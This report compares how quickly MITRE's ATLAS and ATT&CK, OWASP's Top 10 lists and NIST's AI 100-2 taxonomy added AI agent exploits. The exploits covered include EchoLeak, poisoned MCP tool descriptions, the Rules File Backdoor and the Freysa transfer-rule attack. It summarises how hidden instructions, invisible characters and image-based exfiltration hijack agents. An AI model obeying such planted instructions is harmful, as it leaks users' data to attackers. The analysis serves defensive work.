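MITRE's ATT&CK now also covers some AI attacks. MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026, 168 days after version 19. It includes an entry for a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure, and new AI-related techniques in the part that covers company networks. That part now contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. MITRE divides the AI additions into "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques.

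Because of ATT&CK's evidence rule, a defender can assume that real attackers have used these techniques. Poisoned tool descriptions would not qualify under that rule on the evidence in the July 2026 ATLAS file.

A list of techniques can also omit what makes an AI-assisted attack dangerous. Anthropic gave an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 the highest possible risk score, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent carried out its stages in sequence, even though each step could match a technique that ATT&CK had listed for years.

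## How OWASP revises its lists

OWASP described EchoLeak in a blog post 33 days after Aim Labs published the attack, but took 181 days to use it as an example in one of its ranked lists. The blog post was a quick round-up of recent incidents, while a ranked list takes months of drafting, voting and review. The last two editions of OWASP's list for language-model applications came out about 20 months apart.

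### From draft to published list

The lists come from OWASP's GenAI Security Project, an open community whose volunteers suggest, discuss and rank risks. Many of the volunteers work for companies that build AI systems or sell security products. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) said the project had more than 30,000 members and that hundreds of experts had contributed to its latest list.

OWASP's list of ten risks for agents took more than a year to produce. John Sotiropoulos co-leads the group responsible, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) names nine people in its core team. The team built on OWASP's earlier paper about threats to agents and combined reports of real incidents with expert opinion. It published an early draft and consulted outside organisations, including NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that reviewers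 sent thousands of comments. A review board, whose members included NIST's adversarial AI lead and Zenity's chief technology officer, also checked the list.

A list that takes this long to produce can still include recent attacks. OWASP had been working on the list for at least six months when EchoLeak became public in June 2025 and an intruder planted the malicious prompt in Amazon Q in July. It used both as examples when it launched the list in December. The Amazon Q example appeared 149 days after the intrusion and 52 days before MITRE's case study. An attack published just after the launch would have had to wait for a second edition, and there was no sign of one by 5 December 2026.

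For the language-model list, the community also votes on which risks matter most. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a page on an anonymous reference site, describes the list as of April 2026 and mentions a 2026 community questionnaire. The new edition came out in August, so OWASP was probably collecting opinions at least three months earlier. An exploit published after the vote could still appear in an entry's text but could hardly affect the ranking.

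OWASP doesn't always use the same name for a risk. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the first risk for agents Agent Goal Hijack, but OWASP (2025) called it Agent Behavior Hijacking in a press release the next day. A search for one name could miss pages that use the other.

### Three editions and a second list

| Document | Published | Contents or main change |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications, first edition | 2023 | Ten risks for applications built on language models |
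| Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition | November 2024 | Only three categories unchanged |
| Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations | February 2025 | OWASP's first taxonomy of threats to agents |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 9 December 2025 | Ten risks for agents, with version 1.1 of the threats paper |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition | 3 August 2026 | Same ten categories, eight in new positions and one renamed |

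The date and the count for the 2025 edition come from the anonymous reference site. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) gives 3 August on its download page, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives 4 August. OWASP's press release appeared on 2 September, and using that as the publication date instead of 3 August would add 30 days to every lag.

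The ten-entry format follows OWASP's original Top 10 for web applications, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. To give a new attack its own entry, OWASP has to remove or combine existing ones. In 2026, it widened the old entries instead of removing or combining any.

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security company Invicti, lists the changes. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio and instructions that persist in an agent's memory. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers tool definitions and retrieved documents. Improper Output Handling now explicitly covers applications that automatically load outside resources named in a model's answer. EchoLeak used this method to extract data, and OWASP added the method to the entry 418 days after EchoLeak became public.

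When OWASP widens an existing entry to cover a new exploit, defenders have more to read but no new name to search for. It is also harder to measure how long OWASP took to include the exploit, because the entry keeps its title and the new material may be a paragraph deep inside it.

OWASP can remove a category shortly before it would have been useful. The 2023 list, which CrowdStrike describes, included Insecure Plugin Design, a category for flaws in the add-ons that connect a model to other software. OWASP left it out of the 2025 edition. A few months later, Invariant Labs showed how to poison the descriptions of MCP tools, which do much the same job as plugins. The old category would not have named that attack, but it would have given defenders a reason to examine the tools.

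OWASP can also make room for new attacks by starting another list, as it did for agents and later for MCP. According to Invicti, the two main lists differ in that the language-model list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. OWASP recommends using both for agents, since neither covers all the risks. Adding lists gives OWASP more places to put new attacks, but defenders then have more lists to check.

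### Weighing votes against incidents

Until 2026, OWASP ranked its language-model list by practitioners' judgment alone. For the new edition, the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to sort the records and that 6,639 of them, about 86%, had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

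Invicti gives the weights as three-quarters for the vote and one-quarter for the incidents. If both are on the same scale, the calculation is:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident record

Prompt injection came first both in the vote and overall, though on incident counts alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which developers work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

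A weighted average of ranks alone could not have produced this result. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents agreed fully on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which finished second. If both ranked it second, its weighted rank is 2. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and at best 11th in the incidents, so its weighted rank would be at least 3.5, behind Sensitive Information Disclosure. OWASP must have either used scores that reflect how far apart the risks were or adjusted for the defence effect.

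Defences could plausibly be keeping the counts low, but this is hard to verify. Invicti goes further than OWASP and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working. The counts would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection, if victims seldom noticed it, or if vendors refused to treat reports as vulnerabilities. The Rules File Backdoor has no CVE, so a count drawn largely from vulnerability databases could easily omit it.

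Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti attributes the low vote to voters who still thought of wrong answers as something a person reads in a chat window, even though agents now act on them.

### How a new exploit gets in

A researcher's first demonstration of an attack may add only one record to the incident data, while older risks have hundreds. A new exploit class therefore depends almost entirely on the vote to get onto the list.

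A new class of risk has a fair chance of ranking well because votes count for 75% of the overall score and incidents for 25%. If each is scored out of 100, a new class with 80 for votes and 0 for incidents gets 60 overall, the same as an established risk with 50 for votes and 90 for incidents. With equal weights, the new class would get 40 and the established risk 70. A class with no votes could get at most 25, however many incidents it had caused.

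In their launch announcement for the agent list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real case for six of the ten risks, but none for Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures or two others. In a talk a month later, Sotiropoulos illustrated Insecure Inter-Agent Communication with a hypothetical attacker who registers a fake agent and intercepts messages meant for the real one. OWASP's experts had therefore listed the risk before they had a well-known attack to cite, which ATT&CK's rules would not have allowed.

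However, experts can only vote for what they have heard of. In June 2026, OWASP formed an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with security practice (Poireault, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*). The council could bring new research to voters sooner, but it was formed too late to have much influence on the August edition.

### Round-ups, trackers and guides

OWASP's fastest regular outlet is its incident round-up, a blog post that summarises recent attacks and matches them to entries in its lists. Readers can suggest cases through an online form or a Slack channel. The round-up published on 14 July 2025 had 14 cases (OWASP, 2025). One used the name "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions hidden in MCP tool descriptions. Another described EchoLeak and included Aim Labs' term "scope violation".

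The table counts days from the first public account of each attack. The last row shows when OWASP next revised its language-model list, which already covered all three attacks in broad terms.

| OWASP outlet | Poisoned tool descriptions | EchoLeak | Rules File Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-up, 14 July 2025 | 104 | 33 | not included |
| List for agents, 9 December 2025 | 252 (broad) | 181 (named example) | 266 (broad) |
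| MCP Top 10 beta, by 15 March 2026 | at most 348 | – | – |
| Language-model list, 3 August 2026 | 489 | 418 | 503 |

The round-up included two of the attacks months before the lists did, but it omitted the Rules File Backdoor, which Pillar had published within the period it covered. OWASP presents the round-ups as a selection, so an attack's absence is weak evidence that the project didn't know of it.

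The July 2025 round-up also shows that publishing quickly can make a report less reliable. It attributes the tool poisoning to "attackers" who exploited GPT-4.1, although a year later MITRE still had not recorded a real attack through a poisoned tool description. Its category labels also don't match the list in force at the time. It labels LLM07 as Insecure Plugin Design in one case and Insufficient Authentication in another, but LLM07 in the 2025 edition was System Prompt Leakage. Incident totals based on these labels would be unreliable because they would mix different risks.

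OWASP describes its round-ups as quarterly, but its archive appears to have none between July 2025 and April 2026. The next one, dated 14 April by OWASP (2026), covers 1 January to 11 April 2026, so no round-up seems to cover attacks from the second half of 2025, such as the postmark-mcp theft. Attacks within the covered period were listed between 3 and 103 days after they happened. One of them was a breach of Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT, as SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports. ATT&CK added what appears to be the same campaign 182 days after the round-up.

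OWASP has since published round-ups for the second and third quarters of 2026. The second-quarter round-up has only six cases. The third-quarter round-up matches each case to the 2026 editions of both lists and gives CVE numbers where they exist, which should prevent a repeat of the 2025 mislabelling.

OWASP's agent security group also keeps a tracker on GitHub, which can be updated faster still. It is a table of exploits and incidents, with a date, a summary, the matching threats and links for each. Anyone can propose a new row, so in principle an attack could appear within a day of its publication, but someone has to notice that it is missing. On 11 May 2026, a GitHub user, ppcvote (2026), proposed adding an attack that had happened about 18 months earlier, in November 2024. The target was Freysa, an AI agent that controlled cryptocurrency and had one rule, never to approve a transfer out.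 The attack redefined what the agent's transfer function meant. ppcvote wrote that the tracker had no cases involving agents of this kind.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an unofficial public index, matches each of its more than 7,000 incidents to OWASP's two main lists and to ATLAS. Its size makes it useful for finding earlier cases of a known attack, but it is less useful for identifying new kinds of attack because each incident has to fit an existing category.

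OWASP also publishes guides and cheat sheets between editions. By December 2025 it had cheat sheets on MCP, and *OWASP*, another page on the anonymous reference site, dates OWASP's guide to building secure MCP servers to 16 February 2026. That was 321 days after the Invariant Labs disclosure and 27 days before the earliest known date for the MCP Top 10. In November 2026 OWASP issued *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, the second version of its guide to securing agents. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page online guide, changes continually instead of in fixed editions. Individual attack pages, like the one on MCP tool poisoning, have no schedule either. OWASP can name an attack in any of these as soon as a volunteer writes the text, but none of them gives the attack a numbered place in a list that other organisations use.

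### The argument for stable lists

Other organisations build on OWASP's categories, so every change makes work for them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to the agent threats paper or build it into their products, and that an NVIDIA safety framework refers heavily to OWASP's separate guide to threat modelling for agents. At least three security testing tools, Pensar, Agentic Radar and AI&ME, use OWASP's categories. OWASP also trains developers with FinBot, a simulated financial application where they practise attacking agents. Its *Agentic Security Initiative* offers a mapping between the agent list and AIUC-1, an outside standard for AI agents, so companies that check themselves against one can reuse that work for the other. If the categories changed every month, the tools, lessons and mappings would soon be out of date.

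Even one revision can cause confusion, because a code can change meaning. Respan, a software vendor, warns that the 2026 reshuffle "has a practical cost". LLM07 meant Insecure Plugin Design in 2023, System Prompt Leakage in 2025 and Misinformation in 2026, so an audit report that cites LLM07 without a year could refer to any of the three.

Stability also protects the ranking from a single unusual year. Invicti describes the low weight for incidents as deliberate, because one year of records should not override the judgment of hundreds of people who work with these systems daily. The records depend heavily on what victims report and what databases accept, so a sudden rise in one category may reflect a change in reporting.

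The 2026 edition also has a single appendix that matches its ten risks to specific versions of nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Readers can therefore tell which ATLAS entries OWASP meant, but the appendix won't reflect later changes. MITRE reorganised its entries for poisoned tools on 31 July 2026, three days before the OWASP list came out. If the appendix uses an earlier ATLAS release, those entries were already out of date when the list was published.

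Public criticism of OWASP's pace is scarce. Tal Skverer of the security company Astrix called the agent list "a remarkably quick turnaround". Shankar Krishnan of PromptArmor, which demonstrated the attack on Slack AI, said that agents are changing "at a pace that nobody can keep up with". Both comments come from supporters whom OWASP quoted in its own press releases, so neither is independent. Krishnan was arguing for shared resources, but such rapid change is also a good reason to doubt a list that stays fixed for 20 months.

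New attacks can appear between editions, as happened with MCP. Anthropic introduced MCP in the same month that OWASP released the 2025 edition of its language-model list. Before the next edition, researchers had disclosed tool poisoning and an attacker had used a malicious MCP server to steal companies' email. A team that used only that list had no updated guidance on checking tool descriptions.

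The arguments for stability are much stronger for the numbers and categories that other organisations depend on than for the examples inside each entry. OWASP could keep the numbers fixed for several years and add dated examples every month, so that new attacks would appear quickly without breaking anyone's tools or audits. In 2026 it kept the same ten categories but renumbered eight of them, so users had to update their references.

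## How NIST revises its taxonomy and guidance

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, came out on 24 March 2025. Pillar published its report on poisoned instruction files six days before that release, and Invariant Labs disclosed poisoned tool descriptions eight days after it. No final NIST publication appears to name either attack. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, with a new index of attacks on agents.

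### Purpose and numbering

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe AI 100-2 as a common language for other standards and practice guides to draw on. They based it on published research and conversations with experts, and chose the attacks that were most widely studied and effective at the time. An exploit known only from one company's blog post is unlikely to count as widely studied, however serious it is, whereas MITRE can add it to ATLAS after a single demonstration.

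The index first separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's objective: disrupting a system (NISTAML.01), corrupting its results (.02), extracting private information (.03), misusing it (.04) or compromising its supply chain (.05). It lists 23 numbered attack classes under these objectives. Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, is listed under the first three because an attacker can use it to disable an assistant, mislead its user or leak data.

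NIST sorts attacks by objective, which creates duplicate entries. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, points out that Indirect Prompt Injection and Misaligned Outputs (NISTAML.027) describe the same attacks from different angles. Model Poisoning has three numbers. Two teams that count attacks by NIST number could therefore get different totals from the same incidents.

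### Editions and dates

NIST took 302 days to turn the first draft of AI 100-2 into a final edition. Oprea and Vassilev (2023) published the draft on 8 March 2023 and accepted comments until 30 September. The final edition followed on 4 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats*. In December 2020, NIST was still reviewing comments on an earlier draft taxonomy, NISTIR 8269 (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Machine Learning*, archived copy).

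The 2025 edition came 445 days after the first. It restructured the section on generative AI and added the index, according to a NIST bulletin. NIST's editorial review board approved the edition on 20 March 2025, and NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) gives 24 March as the release date.

NIST uploaded a corrected PDF of the edition on 1 April 2025, the day of the Invariant Labs notification. NIST's publication record lists only new author affiliations and better text descriptions of the figures as changes, so the PDF's date could mislead anyone who uses it to date the edition.

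The review board approved the 2025 edition two days after Pillar's report, so the authors had no realistic chance of including that attack. The lag between the report and the edition's broad coverage of poisoned instruction files was 6 days. The lag is negative only if we count the January 2024 edition, which already dealt with attacks on generative AI.

NIST can take as long to correct an error as to add a new attack. In June 2025 it noted an error on the page where the index begins and left the correction for a future revision. The next draft appeared 17 months later.

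Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published that draft 595 days after the 2025 edition and are accepting comments until 18 December. The draft has a new number, SP 2400-102, and NIST's description of it uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" throughout, as an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires of federal agencies. Someone searching for "AI 100-2" or "AI agents" could easily miss the draft.

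After comments closed in 2023, NIST took 96 days to publish the final edition. The same interval would put the next edition in late March 2027, two years after the current one. This estimate is rough because it rests on one precedent, and NIST may be trying to move faster, since it has allowed 39 days for comments this time instead of 206.

### What the 2025 edition covers

Vassilev and colleagues devote two paragraphs to agent security. They warn that agents can be vulnerable to many of the same attacks as other generative AI, and that their ability to act adds risks. They write that security research on agents "is still in its early stages".

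They also cite AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious text in a tool's results can hijack an agent. That test would not show how an agent handles a poisoned tool description, which reaches the model before any tool runs.

The edition's general categories cover more attacks than its section on agents suggests. Indirect prompt injection requires only what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change something the model will read while it is running. NIST's examples are documents and web pages, but tool descriptions and rules files also fit. The edition also describes hiding instructions in parts of a resource that people don't see, as Pillar did with invisible characters, and malicious emails that make an assistant send copies to the user's contacts, as Radware later showed with ZombieAgent. NIST did not have to revise the taxonomy to cover these attacks.

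EchoLeak fits the NIST taxonomy best. Compromising Connected Resources (NISTAML.039) covers prompt injections that make a model leak private information from sources it can access, for example by making an email assistant forward messages to an attacker. Under a related class, Leaking Information from User Interactions (NISTAML.036), NIST notes that attackers can use image rendering to get data out. NIST published this 79 days before EchoLeak became public and 22 days before MITRE created its technique for the same step.

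Someone looking up EchoLeak would still have to combine the two entries. NISTAML.039 doesn't mention images, and NISTAML.036 is mainly about persuading users to reveal information. Neither entry distinguishes thefts that need a click from those that don't. The entries therefore match EchoLeak only partly, though more closely than anything in the edition matches poisoned tools or instruction files.

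Some attacks on agents fall outside AI 100-2, which leaves conventional cyberattacks on AI systems to other taxonomies. It mentions third-party plugins as a supply chain risk, but its only numbered supply chain class is Model Poisoning. The postmark-mcp theft, in which ordinary malicious code copied emails to the attacker, has no obvious place in the index because nobody manipulated a model. Kiribuchi and colleagues also found a gap when they compared their own list with NIST's, which had no equivalent to their category for code injection.

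The edition's advice is harder to apply to new exploits than its categories are. Its defences against indirect prompt injection include filtering instructions out of third-party data and telling the model to disregard instructions in untrusted data. These make sense for an incoming email, but not for a rules file or a tool description, which has to contain instructions to be useful. The edition's broader recommendation, to design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed, applies to all three exploit classes.

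### Other work on agent security

NIST has several other projects that could name these attacks, but none is known to have done so.

On 8 January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on the security of AI agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) covers systems that combine several agents and may run with little or no human oversight. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* reports that the questions concerned threats, technical controls, security assessments, deployment safeguards and research priorities. Responses were due by 9 March. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plans to use them in its guidelines, so the request may lead to named entries later.

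The control overlays could be more useful to defenders than a taxonomy entry. An overlay selects controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. Reddy and Gujral had to match EchoLeak to those controls themselves, and an overlay for agents would spare others much of that work. On 14 August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST's descriptions in *COSAiS Use Cases* are general and mention no exploits.

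The first detailed overlay outline, from January 2026, was for predictive AI. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists the two agent overlays as proposed use cases and has no draft of either. According to the page, the overlays will draw on the 2025 edition of AI 100-2. Unless NIST switches to the new edition, they will use a taxonomy with two paragraphs on agents.

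NIST is also writing a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to AI. After a concept paper, a workshop and months of community meetings, it published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. Seven of the nine authors work for MITRE. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The profile is organised by what a security programme should achieve, which leaves little room for individual exploits except as examples.

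NIST discussed the profile and the overlays together at a workshop on 14 January 2026, according to the agenda for its *Cyber AI Workshop #2* (2026). More than 400 people attended another workshop, on 14 May, about how organisations should handle AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November, 172 days later. It lists updated incident response guidelines and better sharing of incident information as future work.

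| NIST document or project | Latest step | Status | Coverage of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, 2025 edition | 24 March 2025 | Final | All broadly, with a partial match for EchoLeak |
| Profile for AI | 16 December 2025 | Preliminary draft | None named, as far as is known |
| Request for information on agents | 8 January 2026 | Closed 9 March 2026 | None named, as far as is known |
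| Overlays for agents | Project page of 20 October 2026 | Proposed, no draft listed | None named |
| Incident management report | 2 November 2026 | Final | None named, as far as is known |
| SP 2400-102 | 9 November 2026 | Draft, open for comment | New agent index, entries not listed in NIST's announcement |

Lack of awareness doesn't explain the missing names. Vassilev, the lead author of AI 100-2, and Hyrum Anderson, another author of the 2025 edition, sat on the review board for OWASP's agent list. Sotiropoulos spoke at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence on 21 January 2026, according to the event record for *Agentic AI* (2026). Sotiropoulos's slides cover EchoLeak and a GitHub MCP tool with malicious metadata. NIST hosts the slides, so a search of its website for "EchoLeak" can return a result dated 224 days after the attack's publication, but they are OWASP's material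 and don't count as a NIST entry.

### Open lags

The November 2026 draft could end all three lags. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and that its new index will allow precise references to those attacks. The announcement doesn't list the index's entries, so the draft column below shows what each lag would be if the index names the attack.

| Exploit class and starting point | 2025 edition (days, broad coverage) | 2026 draft, if it names the attack (days) | No named entry in a final edition by 5 December 2026 (days) |
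|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned instruction files, 18 March 2025 | 6 | 601 | more than 627 |
| Poisoned tool descriptions, 1 April 2025 | −8 | 587 | more than 613 |
| Theft without a click, from EchoLeak, 11 June 2025 | −79 (partial match) | 516 | more than 542 |
| Theft without a click, from the Bard post, 19 October to 4 November 2023 | 506 to 522 (partial match) | 1,101 to 1,117 | more than 1,127 |

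The figures in the last column are minimums because they keep growing until NIST publishes a final entry. A draft entry should count but be marked as a draft, like OWASP's beta entry for tool poisoning.

The figures for theft without a click also depend on how strictly one defines a named entry. If NISTAML.039 counts as one, NIST covered the class 79 days before EchoLeak and at most 522 days after the Bard post. Under a stricter definition that excludes it, the lag has not ended.

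### The value of fixed terms

Contracts and regulations can cite a dated edition knowing that its text won't change. A buyer could require a supplier to test for NISTAML.015 as defined in the 2025 edition, and the definition would stay the same for the life of the contract. ATLAS is less suitable unless the contract specifies a release, because MITRE can change an entry's meaning without changing its number, as it did with AI Agent Tool Poisoning in July 2026.

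Vassilev and colleagues note that AI 100-2 is voluntary and creates no legal requirement or defence, so its terms would bind a company only if a contract or regulation adopted them. The terms are already useful as a reference. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues match their eleven types of attack to NIST's numbers, which lets readers in Japan and the United States compare guidance.

The new edition will test this stability because NIST has changed the document's number and replaced "AI" with "SI". NIST has left earlier publications unaltered, so an old citation will still lead to the same text, but a contract that refers only to "NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy" may soon be ambiguous.

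Critics disagree about whether NIST's categories are too broad or too narrow. Kiribuchi and colleagues prefer fewer categories and put six of NIST's classes under prompt injection. Cisco argues in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that AI 100-2, ATLAS and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the threat. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the postmark-mcp theft supports its point about NIST. Broader categories can cover more new exploits without revision, but defenders learn less from them about where to look.

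NIST has argued for faster updates to AI security. In June 2026 it announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). A company can update its defences while the terms for attacks stay fixed, so this doesn't require a new taxonomy every month. But a company that relied on AI 100-2 to decide what to monitor would have had no new NIST categories for agents between March 2025 and the draft of November 2026.

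## What makes an update fast or slow

How long a taxonomy takes to add an exploit seems to depend most on how specific the entry has to be and how many people have to agree on it. Release schedules matter a lot at NIST and OWASP but much less at MITRE. Whether the exploit has a CVE seems to make no difference.

The cases can rule out an explanation more easily than they can prove one. EchoLeak's long wait shows that a CVE isn't enough to get an attack included quickly, but CVEs could still help a little on average. The 20 agent attacks with exact dates aren't enough to settle that, because MITRE created all their case studies on eight days. Attacks in the same batch share whatever delayed or sped up that batch, so the sample size is effectively closer to eight than to 20.

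### Release schedules

If release schedules caused the lag, each attack would appear in the first release after it was published. NIST comes closest to this pattern. An attack published the day after the March 2025 edition of AI 100-2 could not appear for at least 594 days, until the November 2026 draft, however serious it was. OWASP's language-model list had a similar gap of about 20 months between releases.

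MITRE does not always add a disclosed attack in its next release. After Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning, MITRE created other agent case studies on four dates before it added one on tool poisoning. It also left EchoLeak out of four batches. More frequent releases would probably not have gotten either attack added sooner, because MITRE had already passed up several chances to add them.

MITRE announced a switch to monthly releases in May 2026. Comparing inclusion times before and after the switch doesn't reliably show its effect, because the result depends on which old attacks MITRE happened to add afterward.

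| Agent case studies compared | Median lag (days) |
|---|---|
| 16 created before the switch | 227 |
| 4 created after it | 183 |
| The same 4 plus EchoLeak | 309 |
| Only the 2 for attacks from 2026 | 55 |

EchoLeak is not among the 20 attacks because ATLAS dates it only to the month, but MITRE added it in June 2026. Monthly releases seem to have cut the median lag by 44 days if EchoLeak is excluded, but lengthened it by 82 days if it is included. Neither figure is much evidence of how quickly MITRE now handles a new attack.

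A better test would group attacks by publication date and count how many had an ATLAS case study within, say, six months. It would need a list of attacks from a source other than MITRE, such as OWASP's round-ups, because attacks missing from ATLAS would otherwise not be counted.

### Discoverers and partners

The dates fit fairly well with the idea that attacks enter ATLAS sooner when companies that work with MITRE find them. Microsoft is one of the 16 organisations in the latest phase of the Secure AI project. It published accounts of the SesameOp malware, the Semantic Kernel flaw and the attack on Claude Code's GitHub version, and MITRE had case studies of them 51, 54 and 56 days later, respectively.

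In two pairs of similar attacks, ATLAS added a case study sooner for the one by Zenity, which contributes techniques to ATLAS. In August 2024, Zenity and PromptArmor demonstrated attacks on workplace assistants within 12 days of each other, both by planting text for the assistant to find. ATLAS added a case study of Zenity's attack on Copilot after 218 days and of PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI after 444 days. In June 2025, Zenity and Aim Labs each demonstrated data theft by email from a Microsoft assistant. ATLAS added a case study of Zenity's attack after 130 to 159 days and of Aim Labs' EchoLeak after 384 days.

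Among the 20 dated attacks, the three from Microsoft or Zenity have lags of 54, 56 and 218 days. The other 13, excluding OpenClaw, have a median lag of 359 days.

Two of those three attacks are from 2026, which makes the comparison less fair, since only quick entries could have appeared by July. But other attacks published in 2026 were not added as quickly. ZombieAgent was added 204 days after publication, and the hackerbot-claw campaign was still missing 151 days after its last known activity.

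It is harder to say why partners' attacks enter sooner. A company that knows the ATLAS format might submit a finished draft, or MITRE's staff might notice their partners' research first. Zenity helped write the SesameOp case study, but it isn't clear who drafted the other two Microsoft cases.

MITRE can add an attack quickly even when its discoverer isn't a current partner. It documented the four OpenClaw attacks in 3 to 12 days, though none of their discoverers is among the 16 partner organisations. One discoverer, HiddenLayer, had also used hidden instructions against Anthropic's computer-use agent in October 2024. MITRE took 463 days to add that attack and three days to add HiddenLayer's similar attack on OpenClaw, so the discoverer's identity can't explain the difference.

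### Public attention

The OpenClaw case supports the idea that public attention speeds up an entry. MITRE's rapid-response process is meant for major AI events, so MITRE may choose what to rush partly based on public attention.

EchoLeak is a strong counterexample to the idea that attention determines how quickly an attack is documented. It was also widely covered, yet MITRE took at least four months longer to document EchoLeak and tool poisoning than the Rules File Backdoor. Nobody has measured how much attention each attack received, but OWASP's July 2025 round-up gives a rough idea of what practitioners had noticed. It included EchoLeak and tool poisoning but not the Rules File Backdoor, which should therefore have come last if attention decided the order.

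Urgency might explain the speed of an update better than attention does, but it doesn't fit every case. OpenClaw's users could protect themselves if they learned of the attacks in time, whereas Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before it became public. MCP users were still exposed when Invariant Labs published its demonstration, yet that attack wasn't added to a taxonomy for a year.

The poisoned OpenClaw skill is the attack most similar to tool poisoning. Researchers demonstrated both attacks, and both hid instructions in an add-on that the user had installed. The skill had a case study after 11 days, compared with 364 days for tool poisoning. The likely reasons for the difference are that MITRE had a team ready to respond by February 2026, and that researchers had published four attacks on one popular product within ten days. A lack of suitable terms doesn't explain it, because MITRE documented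 the skill 52 days before it created the technique AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

### Real attacks and CVEs

There is little sign that MITRE adds real attacks to ATLAS faster than demonstrations. ATLAS dates a demonstration against Cursor through a web-scraping tool to 24 June 2025. The Amazon Q intrusion, a real attack, began 19 days later. MITRE created both case studies on 30 January 2026.

MITRE created its case studies of the postmark-mcp theft and the Invariant Labs demonstration on the same day, 31 March 2026. The theft, a real attack, had the shorter lag (182 to 211 days, compared with 364) only because it happened about half a year later. If MITRE had given the theft priority, its case study could have gone into the batch of 30 January or 6 February.

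SesameOp was much quicker, at 51 days, but Microsoft reported it, so we can't tell how much of the speed was due to the attack being real. Neither hackerbot-claw nor TrapDoor, both real attacks from 2026, had been added to ATLAS by the end of July. Real use matters much more in ATT&CK, which has a stricter evidence rule.

The four OpenClaw attacks are the best test of whether a CVE speeds up an update, because they share a product, a team at MITRE and nearly the same dates. Only the attack that used a stolen login token exploited a flaw with a CVE, and it entered ATLAS on the same day as the other three. MITRE handled the four as a group, which could hide a small effect, but EchoLeak's long delay despite its CVE also suggests that a CVE makes little difference. CVEs probably matter more at OWASP, which drew on vulnerability databases for a quarter of its 2026 ranking.

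### How specific an entry has to be

The measured lag depends on how specific an entry must be to count as covering an attack. Comparing entries for a single attack in a single taxonomy helps test this, because the discoverer, publicity and maintainers are the same. MITRE's ATLAS had a general supply chain technique almost four years before Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning. MITRE named the use of a poisoned tool 304 days after the disclosure, the poisoning itself after 363 days and tool shadowing after 486 days. The lag therefore varies by 182 days among the three specific entries.

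The lag is longer when only a specific entry counts as inclusion. This is partly a matter of definition, because a stricter standard can't shorten the lag, but specific entries also take longer to write. In July 2026, MITRE divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into sub-techniques for poisoned descriptions, malicious code and poisoned responses. By then it had case studies of the Invariant Labs demonstration, which used descriptions, and of postmark-mcp, which used code. In April 2025, nobody yet knew of a malicious MCP server like postmark-mcp, so there was less reason to separate malicious code from poisoned descriptions.

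Experts also disagree about how much detail is enough. In autumn 2025, MITRE added a technique to ATLAS for stealing data through an agent's tools. That December, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* still rated ATLAS "No" for its coverage of multi-agent systems and tools, and rated NIST and OWASP "Partial". Cisco is not a neutral judge, since it gave its own framework "Yes" on all seven of its measures. But anyone who accepted its rating of ATLAS would have considered it still behind, while others would have said it had caught up.

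### Staff and funding

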